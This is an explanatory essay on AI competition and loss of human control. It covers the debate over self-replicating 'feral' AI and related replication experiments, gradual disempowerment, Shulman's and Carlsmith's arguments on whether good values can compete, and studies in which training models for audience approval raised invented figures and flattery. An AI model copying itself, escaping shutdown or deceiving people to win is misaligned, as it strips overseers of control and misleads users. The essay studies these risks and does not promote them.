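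Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). As stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

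They also argued that breeding can go wrong even while humans control it. Testers of a very complex system can observe only its behavior, so they may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. An AI that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate. Their point about Wuhan was that scientists already knew the routes by which new diseases pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

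In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that precaution can itself cause harm. For example, Denmark and several other countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he was open to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and the Rio wording already restricts precaution to cost-effective measures. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the catastrophe is.

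Boudry argued that language models only appear to deceive, because a model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anybody once it is in use. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that companies retrain models that behave deceptively. If behaviour that is detected is less likely to survive into the next version, behaviour that escapes detection has an advantage.

The two sides ended up close on policy. Boudry endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, the most important safeguard that Müller's team wanted.

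### Can models copy themselves and keep running?

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues wrote that no known AI agent could fully replicate itself. By July they were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, in one case without being explicitly told to.

Results from tests of AI self-replication changed quickly over this period. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, found that both open and proprietary models faced significant obstacles to persistent self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of the skills needed for it were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

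In May 2026 the group Palisade Research reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had copied itself in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for the older Claude Opus 4. These figures appear in Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news report based on one by TechCrunch. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly thought this was probably the first demonstration of its kind. He also said that the test computers were unusually easy targets and such large models would be easy to notice on a monitored network.

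Smaller models would be less conspicuous. In October Anthropic reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete them in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expected small models to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Anthropic thought these models would spread slowly but be hard to shut down.

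Staying in operation seems harder than copying. Albeu reports that models in the UK institute's tests had trouble passing identity checks and keeping their copies running for long periods. Renting a server also usually requires a means of payment. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought unauthorised copying might be more likely inside an AI company, which already has the equipment to run powerful models.

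These results support the view of Müller's team on how soon AIs might be able to go feral. They are not yet evidence of evolution, because selection cannot act on identical copies.

### Conditions a regulator could check

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which one a product belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed that regulators examine five properties of an AI system:

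- Replication: whether it can start new copies or instances by itself.
- Heredity: whether its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist.
- Variation: whether it can rewrite, retrain or merge parts of itself, or create new tools.
- Selection: whether rewards, market success or skill at evasion affect which versions survive.
- Access: whether it can use browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's internal systems.

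They cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. It clearly has variation, and its changes persist, but an agent that improves itself is not yet a population. Assessing all five properties would show this difference, while testing ability alone might not.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and merged models. They would also allow release only under conditions such as no unsupervised self-deployment, no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, and successful shutdown tests. An auditor could check most of these conditions, but they are mainly yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh do not specify how much variation or selection would be too much. The records would also be least complete for the AIs that matter most, since someone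 who deliberately released a self-replicating agent would be unlikely to document its ancestry.

### A merger instead of a takeover

Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might replace humans or at least dominate them. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Michael Hochberg and the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued that humans and AI could instead become a new, larger unit of selection if they grew dependent enough on each other. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguished transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create such a unit.

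*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares a merger of humans and AIs to the ancient fusion of two microbes from which all complex cells descend. If humans and AIs could reproduce only together, neither would gain by destroying the other. That would answer Hendrycks, who saw no reason for groups of humans and AIs to outcompete groups of AIs alone. But the merger might take away much of people's independence. An announcement on the German science news service idw notes that many of the great transitions in evolution involved a loss of autonomy.

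Selection can act on human-AI partnerships as wholes only if the partnerships reproduce as units. At present, people have children and companies copy models, so an AI can spread widely even if its users have no children. In Open Forum, Brooks accepts that a lasting symbiosis between people and machines would be a major transition, but argues that the trends Müller's team describes also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Rainey and Hochberg's idea remains speculative, and they expect the outcome to depend less on technology than on how governments and other institutions shape the relationship.

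### Control of copying returns to the centre

Müller's team made Bostrom's first premise, fast copying, central again. Christiano and Critch could describe a disaster in which no AI reproduced, but AIs can't form an ecosystem unless they replicate. The second premise, unavoidable variation, also returns in close to its original form. Bostrom expected new types to arise when minds combined modules in new ways, and developers now combine models and adapters.

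Müller and colleagues keep the third premise but apply it to a different trait. They refer to a trade-off between an AI's usefulness and its controllability, so competition erodes human control. Boudry rejects this premise because he thinks customers and companies favour obedient AIs. The fourth premise, that there is no local exit, holds because there are many breeders, and one company's careful selection does not bind anyone who later modifies its models.

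The fifth premise is absent from the exchange. Both sides were concerned with whether humans would stay safe and in charge, and neither made the danger depend on whether the AIs were conscious or had lives worth living.

The sixth part of the earlier argument reappears almost in full. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller's team want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Any power able to enforce that everywhere would be close to a singleton, at least in this matter. Boudry also supports a ban, but he doesn't think survival depends on enforcing it perfectly, because he expects domesticated AIs to help control feral ones.

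## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without selfish AIs

Müller's team and Boudry worried about AIs that escape human control and start to multiply. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future even if no AI escaped, schemed or cared about its own survival. Companies, governments and audiences would keep choosing AI over people because it was cheaper or better, until human choices had little effect.

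Their argument starts from two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People control institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea can't spread unless people pay attention to it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI removed it, they argue, deliberate control would weaken too.

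According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Relying on machines is not enough by itself. For example, a town that depends on one water company is not disempowered in this sense if it can still replace the managers.

### Three systems that need people

People have economic influence largely because they earn and spend wages. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer factory that employs people to make the hammers, keep the accounts and find customers. A technology firm starts selling robots that make hammers much faster and AI agents that run the office. If rival factories buy them, the owner has to do the same or lose customers to cheaper hammers. The former staff then have no wages to spend, so other companies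 have less reason to make what those people want.

How far wages would fall is uncertain. The paper's only chart follows one of several scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh, as Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* In that scenario there is a limit to how complex useful work can be. Machines eventually reach it, and labour's share of income collapses. In another scenario there is no limit, and people keep their share, at least at first.

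Governments that depend on taxes from wages have a reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and productive. Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil, have less reason to. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this comparison to governments that would depend on taxes from AI, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states. Its claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent much of the oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But Saudi citizens have very little say in how their government spends that money. A state that depended on AI revenue might likewise treat people well without having to listen to them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters have stayed in charge, so a state's source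 of revenue doesn't by itself determine whether citizens keep their influence.

Culture has depended on people because ideas that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them. A group teaching that humanity should die out would lose its members and income, and other groups would replace it. If AIs did the group's work and wrote its sermons, it could stay rich and influential. Tom Davidson called this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is otherwise mostly critical.

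### How one loss leads to another

People often use one kind of influence to protect another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for higher taxes on AI, but a government that gets most of its money from AI companies may hesitate to upset them. A general strike achieves nothing if machines do the work. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and that protection might disappear if autonomous weapons replaced them. People could still try to persuade one another, but AI systems might by then write most of what they read.

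*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments pay attention to visible emergencies. In its scenario, set around 2049, governments rush to help industries near collapse while people's role in the economy keeps shrinking. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend.

Feedback between the three systems could also work in people's favour. Davidson asked why systems that now serve people fairly well wouldn't help one another keep doing so. One of the paper's co-authors replied that they could just as easily make one another worse, and worried most about a culture that came to admire handing power to AI as fast as possible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that the paper includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out conflict and organised resistance.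 He still expects that merely anticipating very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that people losing their livelihoods will probably fight back. But resistance works best while institutions still need the people who resist, so its success depends largely on whether it comes early enough.

### Competition without lineages

Hendrycks expected selfish traits to spread because some AIs would leave more copies than others. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require such differences in copying, and the Price equation shows how the two arguments differ. Suppose that people make 80 percent of the decisions in every company in an industry. Five years later they make 30 percent, and no company has grown faster than any other or gone bankrupt. The selection term is zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole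 fall of 50 percentage points, because the change happened within companies.

Now suppose that half the companies stay at 80 percent and the other half stay at 30 percent, but the second half grow to three times their size. The average weighted by company size falls from 55 to 42.5 percent entirely because of selection, since no company has changed how it makes decisions.

Real industries would probably show both effects. The hammer factory's owner can give in or go out of business, so the threat of replacement enforces the choice trap. Culture comes closest to true selection, because people and machines copy some ideas more than others. A government that no longer needs its taxpayers may neglect them even if it has no rivals.

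Boudry and Friederich thought that breeding obedient AIs would prevent selfishness. Obedience gives little protection against gradual disempowerment, because an employer can replace a worker with an obedient AI more easily than with a selfish one.

### Would owners, voters and advisers resist?

Davidson first objected that people would still own property. Like Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, he expected the owners of capital to receive the income once machines did all the work. Capable AIs could invest for them, and AIs that earned wages would have little left to save after paying for their own computing power. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent. Davidson accepted that wealth might end up with very few people, but thought this was different from humanity as a whole losing control.

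Kulveit answered that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, so people who lived on investments or benefits would rely on the state more than workers do now. A second co-author explained that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter replied that these legal limits restrict AIs at least as much as people. They therefore support Davidson's view that wealth would concentrate among a few well-placed humans.

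Voters might also keep control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute wealth to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit doubted that formal power would keep bringing real power. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has much say in what taxes it collects or how the government spends the money.

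A reader pointed out that British kings lost their power in open conflict. Charles I was executed and his son James II was deposed after each had defied Parliament, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The same reader suggested a second cause that fits the paper better: French aristocrats read Voltaire and other witty critics, and some were sincerely convinced. AIs that wrote the most engaging arguments might persuade people to give up power in the same way. But few defenders of the aristocracy could write as well as Voltaire, whereas people who wanted to stay in charge could use AI to write too. Even with 1 percent of the money, they might produce material about as engaging as their opponents'.

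Davidson's strongest objection was that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time for them to reach an agreement. Christiano and Shulman had already made this objection to Critch's production web, and Davidson applied it to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments.

The co-authors had several replies:

- Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones, so better advice may not help.
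- A leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up.
- A government's AIs have to serve somebody. If they serve the institution, its human leaders may end up merely approving their decisions. If they serve a president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship.

The third reply is the most persuasive, because it does not require leaders to be foolish. But its second half describes a human dictator, which is Davidson's point. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He asked whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, since it might govern better than people do. He also thought the process would be slow enough for people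 to study it and respond as it happened.

Co-author David Duvenaud was far more pessimistic. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

The two sides predict outcomes that would look similar to most people. A citizen with no wages, no useful vote and no bargaining power has lost influence whether or not a few hundred owners still have some. The difference affects whether people could regain it, since human rulers can die, quarrel or change their minds.

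### Measuring lost influence

Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also helped look for early signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could lead users to believe falsehoods, let the AI make their moral judgments, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

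The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written.

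Users gave a thumbs-up to these riskier conversations more often than to the average conversation. This supports one step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a company that trains its models to win approval could make the problem worse without meaning to. The share of risky conversations among rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and different people may have started sending ratings.

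The study measures what happens to individuals, not whether institutions still respond to them, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two. People will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win customers while their work reflects human values less and less, the economy could drift from those values even though people still have jobs.

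Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, looked at institutions directly. They recommend tracking how many humans belong to each "decisive coalition", a group whose agreement is enough to settle a question. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux described three ways in which people can lose such decisions. A committee of five can illustrate them:

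- Disenfranchisement: the members leave the decision to software and stop voting.
- AI enfranchisement: AIs take three of the five seats and can form a majority without any humans.
- Agenda control: people keep all five seats, but an AI chooses which two of a hundred proposals they see.

A count of human votes would miss agenda control, so Boudreaux also wants to know how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. A low override rate is ambiguous, though, since people may simply agree with good advice. Moon and Boudreaux's other recommendation avoids this problem by having organisations check whether they could return decisions to humans if necessary, which requires keeping people who still know how to make them.

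*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person with an AI adviser and defines an index of disempowerment:

*D<sub>t</sub>* = *V*<sub>alone</sub> − E(*V<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *V*<sub>alone</sub> is what the person could have achieved with no adviser, and E(*V<sub>t</sub>*) is what they can expect to achieve given the situation at time *t*. Both use the person's original goals. Suppose someone could have reached 100 alone and expects 120 with the adviser. The index is −20, so by this measure the person has gained. But in the model, under certain assumptions, the more influence the adviser has, the less the person can secure while ignoring it. If the amount they can secure that way has dropped from 100 to 60, they are better off only as long as the advice stays good. The model leaves out advice that changes what people want, which is the danger Kulveit emphasised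 when discussing culture.

### Human participation becomes the handicap

Kulveit and colleagues' argument hardly depends on Bostrom's first premise, fast copying. Cheap copies would speed up the replacement of workers, but the economy could also change gradually over decades. Their argument uses his second premise, unavoidable variation, only in the sense that some company or country will always be willing to replace more people.

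*Gradual Disempowerment* keeps the third premise, that valued traits reduce competitiveness, in an unusually broad form. Bostrom thought consciousness and play might be a handicap, and Hendrycks thought honesty might be. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the handicap is human participation, which is slower and more expensive than AI even when every AI is honest. This makes the premise easier to believe, since employers already replace people with cheaper machines. But people's interests can also be served without paying them to take part, and Davidson's objections rely on this.

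The argument also keeps the fourth premise, that there is no local exit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and subsidising human work in important sectors, but a country that did so alone might fall behind. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass such taxes before losing their reason to care about citizens.

This version replaces the fifth premise, that what is lost is worthwhile conscious life, with a concern for human influence and eventually for human survival, since people without resources may be unable to feed themselves. The sixth premise, that only a singleton can prevent the loss, fits it worst. A world government would end competition between states, but if AIs did all its work and fought all its battles, it would need its citizens even less than today's governments do.

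## Carlsmith and Shulman: do good values lower competitiveness?

Most versions of the argument assume that something people value, such as consciousness, honesty or having humans make the decisions, is a handicap in competition. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that this handicap could be close to zero, because agents with good values can spread as fast as any others while the competition lasts and spend their resources on what they value afterwards.

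### Spending later instead of now

Suppose two agents start with equal resources, which grow by 5 percent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends 1 percent of its resources each year on music, leisure or whatever else it values for its own sake. Its size relative to its rival falls by 1 percent a year, whatever the growth rate. After 100 years it is about 37 percent as large as the rival (0.99<sup>100</sup>), and after 500 years less than 1 percent.

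If a third agent has the same tastes as the spender but buys nothing for 100 years, it ends the century exactly as large as the ruthless agent, with about 130 times its original resources to spend. The spender, by then, has bought things worth about 12.5 times its original resources and has 48 times those resources left. By waiting, the patient agent keeps up with the ruthless one and more than doubles what it can eventually spend.

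Shulman was thinking of the race for space that Hanson had modelled in 1998. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations setting out at about the same time: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand. Both send out self-replicating probes, which must already carry enormous databases for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to start creating good lives once the race is over might add one part in a billion to the data, which are only a small part of a probe's mass. Shulman guessed that this might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller gap than a few meteorite impacts could cause.

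The penalty has to be very small because the race is very long. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and travel at constant speeds, with the Eudaimonians slower by a fraction *p*. The Eudaimonians have a 10-light-year head start in the direction away from the Locusts, and stay ahead for 10(1 − *p*)/*p* light-years.

| Eudaimonians slower by | They stay ahead for |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 990 light-years |
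| One part in a million | about 10 million light-years |
| One part in a billion | about 10 billion light-years |
| One part in a trillion | about 10 trillion light-years |

With a 1 percent penalty, the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians before they have crossed their own galaxy. But because the universe is expanding, everything beyond some billions of light-years is permanently out of reach. If the penalty is one part in a trillion, the race therefore ends long before the faster side can benefit from its speed, and the two civilisations share the reachable galaxies about equally.

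Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources for speed, as Hanson's colonists did, as long as this won them more territory than it destroyed. He expected them to stop as the universe filled up. Hanson replied that this could work for a civilisation that held a large part of the original frontier, but required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

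### Copying the winning strategy

In 2019 Christiano proposed a more general version of this idea, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that the humans can decide later how to use it, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

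Suppose that misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans control 1 percent each. If every group competes as well as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99 percent. Humans can most easily copy the AI's strategy when that strategy is to gather resources, since an aligned AI can make the same investments as a misaligned one and pay the profits into a different account.

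Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might not learn how to align AI. Building a very capable AI would then be a good strategy only for somebody who happened to share its goals. Several of the other failures would remain even with aligned AI:

- Humans are fragile. An AI that needs no food or air can threaten to release a plague, and humans can't make a matching threat.
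- Some agents are willing to destroy everything. A group with 1 percent of the resources could threaten to end the world unless it received half of it, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't copy this.
- Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated values.
- Humans care about other things besides the distant future. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to influencing it and the AI devotes all of its own, the AI's share of long-run influence rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

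Christiano concluded that the assumption was not really true but was close enough to use as a starting point. He also pointed out that a majority that can stop a dangerous minority doesn't have to copy it.

Wei Dai objected that an obedient AI would defer to its owner even when the owner was mistaken. If it needed the owner's approval, it also could not use a strategy too subtle for the owner to understand, while a misaligned rival could. Christiano replied that the owner could give a general instruction, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of it, and the AI would work out what the owner would want on reflection. This removes the disadvantage only if the owner can trust the AI's interpretation, which is again the alignment problem.

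### Rivals that value growth itself

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude, gave a talk called *Can Goodness Compete?* He asked whether good values could still lose after researchers had solved alignment.

Carlsmith began by separating labour from the values that direct it and from what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. He was sure that biological humans would eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers. But their values could still be competitive if AIs worked on their behalf, much as the children can be safe without being able to fight.

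The competitive disadvantage of making an AI pursue good aims, which researchers call an alignment tax, can also arise in two ways. It may be technically hard to make an AI pursue anything as difficult to measure as goodness, and better research could reduce that difficulty. Or the aims themselves may put the AI at a disadvantage, for instance by forbidding it to lie, and no technical advance would change this.

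Carlsmith thought that "Meditations on Moloch" had not adequately distinguished two kinds of harmful competition. In the first kind, such as an arms race, both sides would gain from a treaty. He was optimistic about solving many of these problems, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to trust. He was more worried about the second kind, in which a rival wins because of what it values and has no reason to sign a treaty.

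His worst case is a "locust-like" agent, which values growing and consuming resources for their own sake. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy's resources makes the trip to the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paper clips would regret losing the galaxy, so it could agree with its rivals that nobody would burn any. Locusts would refuse because they like burning galaxies. Good agents that refused to burn galaxies would be 1 percent slower, which over such distances is easily enough for the locusts to surround them. If they joined in, they would keep up but destroy much of what they were competing for. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Carlsmith added that this puts the good agents in a weak bargaining position, since the waste hurts them but not the locusts.

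Shulman's answer was to burn resources only while the race lasts and keep the last galaxies for good lives. Those galaxies could be a large part of the total, because half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius. But the Eudaimonians would have to defend them against locusts that still wanted to burn them. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20 percent of the future's value. In the talk, Carlsmith had said he was surprised by people's confidence on this point.

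Less exotic rivals could have an advantage too. They might be willing to lie and steal, or to exploit workers under a cruel but efficient government. They might have no fragile humans to protect, or they might not care whether their successors shared their values, and so skip the work of making sure. Some might win because they never asked whether their strategy was wrong, even if the answer would have horrified them. Liberal democracies have competed well so far, but Carlsmith considered a century of evidence too little to show that no harsher system could beat them.

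When a listener suggested that competition among AIs might work like a market and reward whatever people want, he replied that markets serve whoever has money. Unconscious agents that wanted only staples and paper clips could trade with one another very successfully.

Carlsmith conceded that it was slightly unfair to pick whichever rival suited his argument. A bad agent may have scruples or dependants of its own, and the process that produces real competitors may never produce a pure locust. Another listener pointed out that people are more likely to meet half-locusts. Carlsmith thought the same pressure would still apply, because an agent may gain a small advantage each time it begins to value power for its own sake.

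Carlsmith was unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need spaceships, and therefore advanced science and probably great intelligence. If every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their society would not be the one Bostrom feared, in which no one is conscious. Carlsmith was less hopeful about love, because cooperation that is advantageous need not extend to the weak.

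He also doubted that intelligence would preserve morality, even if there are moral truths for it to discover. In the Forethought interview he imagined a branch of mathematics in which being wrong made a mind more powerful. Strong enough selection would produce minds that were excellent at mathematics but wrong about that branch. In the same way, selection could produce minds that understood almost everything except why they should be good, or that understood this and didn't act on it.

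Carlsmith tentatively concluded that the best futures would require considerable restraint on competition, at least to keep locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful. He found the idea frightening, since whoever decided which values may exist could become a tyrant or stop all change. By the time of the interview he also regretted the word "locust", which makes a wide range of agents sound like pests.

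### What waiting does not protect

In 2004 Bostrom had considered whether a free market could solve the problem without such control. People today divide their income between consumption and investment, and nobody thinks governments need to tax investment to make people consume enough. Eudaemonic agents might likewise invest in efficient, joyless enterprises and later spend the returns on living well, which is close to Shulman's strategy. Bostrom doubted this would work, because property might be insecure, values might drift, and people might leave others to pay for a future they all wanted.

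Insecure property is a small problem for an agent that is still waiting to spend. Bostrom expected the less productive side to be robbed, but an agent that postpones all its spending is as productive as its rivals and becomes the weaker party only when it starts to spend. In Shulman's race, it can start once no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach. A company or country on Earth has no such natural starting point, so it would have to wait, possibly forever, until it had beaten its rivals or somebody could reliably enforce its property rights.

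Drifting values are a more serious problem, because waiting gives them time to drift. Suppose a waiting agent has a 1 percent chance each year of ceasing to care about what it was saving for. Out of 100 such agents, about 37 will still care after a century. Their combined share of resources will have fallen as far as if all 100 had kept their values and spent 1 percent a year, but they will have bought nothing with what they lost. Waiting can still increase the absolute amount held by agents who still care. If resources grow by 5 percent a year, that amount keeps growing as long as fewer than about 4.8 percent of those agents change their minds each year. If more do, it is better to spend at once.

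Shulman expected very little drift in probes that follow fixed instructions, because computers can correct copying errors. For agents that change as they learn, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts". Before modifying itself, an agent would give someone it trusted, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change. A copy that stayed switched off between inspections would not drift, but it would have to judge changes in a world it had not kept up with.

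In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 blog post, Hanson predicted that values would drift towards a conscious desire for more descendants. He argued that evolution has so far given humans a mess of desires that only indirectly lead to descendants, but that enough further selection would produce this simple, abstract goal, because it would help our descendants work out what to do in unfamiliar surroundings. In his view, a strong government would not prevent this, because selection would then favour those who were best at winning its permission to reproduce. The only escape he could see was to stop evolution almost entirely, but he thought the resulting civilisation would risk slowly rotting.

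In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson also predicted that our descendants will take much longer views than people do now. On this he agrees with Christiano, who argued in 2013 that selection favours patience. But if two agents both plan far ahead, and one wants happy people while the other wants copies of itself, both will gather resources first, and selection will barely favour one over the other. Hanson's prediction therefore requires that wanting descendants directly is noticeably more efficient than wanting them as a means to another end. This is plausible for minds like ours, which easily lose sight of distant aims. For a machine that can store its final aim as a few lines of text, the difference in efficiency could be as small as the one Shulman estimated for his probes.

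Waiting longer does not solve the problem of free-riding. Christiano's calculation assumes that each of the 99 human groups invests as single-mindedly as the AI, which is unlikely if a group's members leave the saving to one another. He suggested that a majority might make up the loss by taxing those who save. But the tax would have to apply to every competitor, so it would again require an authority over all of them.

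Also, agents can postpone only what they can buy or create later. Conscious life and play can be created later, because even an unconscious probe can carry an instruction to create people who will enjoy themselves. Shulman's argument is therefore a good reply to Bostrom's original version, as long as the instruction survives and the race ends.

It does much less to protect the traits that later versions of the argument say competition will remove. Hendrycks worried about honesty, and an AI that deceives people to win has already done the harm, even if it plans to be honest afterwards. Müller's team and Kulveit and colleagues worried about human control. People who hand over their decisions to keep up with rivals may be unable to take them back, and an AI developer that plans to be careful only after winning the race could cause a catastrophe before the race ends.

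## What tests on language models show

Researchers can partly test whether competition makes AI systems less honest or less controllable. By late 2026, they had trained language models to win over audiences and had made AI agents share scarce resources. OpenAI had also published accounts of how its model GPT-4o became too flattering, and of its later decisions to restore and then retire it.

These cases involve different processes. Selection among variants requires several versions of a model to exist at the same time. If people copy the dishonest versions more often, the population becomes less honest even though no version has changed. In optimisation, a developer adjusts a single model to raise its score, which may make the model itself less honest. In the Price equation, training a single model changes only the transmission term.

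An experiment may show that training for approval makes a model lie, but not that lying models replace honest ones. Agents can also produce bad results together because they fail to coordinate, even when nobody has copied or retrained any of them.

### Training a model to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to please an audience makes them less truthful. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. The audience at this stage was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages and chose one.

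El and Zou trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages about the same item, and the audience picks a winner by majority vote. Training then raises the probability that the model would write the winning message about that item. The second method, text feedback, adds training to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

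Nobody rewards lying in this procedure, but lying can still increase. Suppose that 3 percent of a model's messages contain an invented figure, and that such a message beats an honest one 60 percent of the time. Among the winning messages, the share with an invented figure is

0.03<sup>2</sup> + 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.6 ≈ 0.036

The first part of the sum covers pairs in which both messages contain an invented figure, and the rest covers pairs in which only one does. A model that learned to imitate the winners perfectly would therefore invent figures in 3.6 percent of its messages. El and Zou ran a single round, and if the advantage stayed the same, it would take about 19 rounds for more than half of the messages to contain invented figures.

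They then set each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting, and used GPT-4o to look for problems in the messages. It counted a post or campaign statement as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post said 80. These are the results for text feedback, which on average raised win rates slightly more than rejection fine-tuning did:

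| Percentage of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** wins | 50 | 50.5 | 50 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| **Elections:** wins | 50 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.9 |
| Invents figures | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Uses populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| **Social media:** wins | 50 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.4 |
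| Invents figures | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encourages harmful acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

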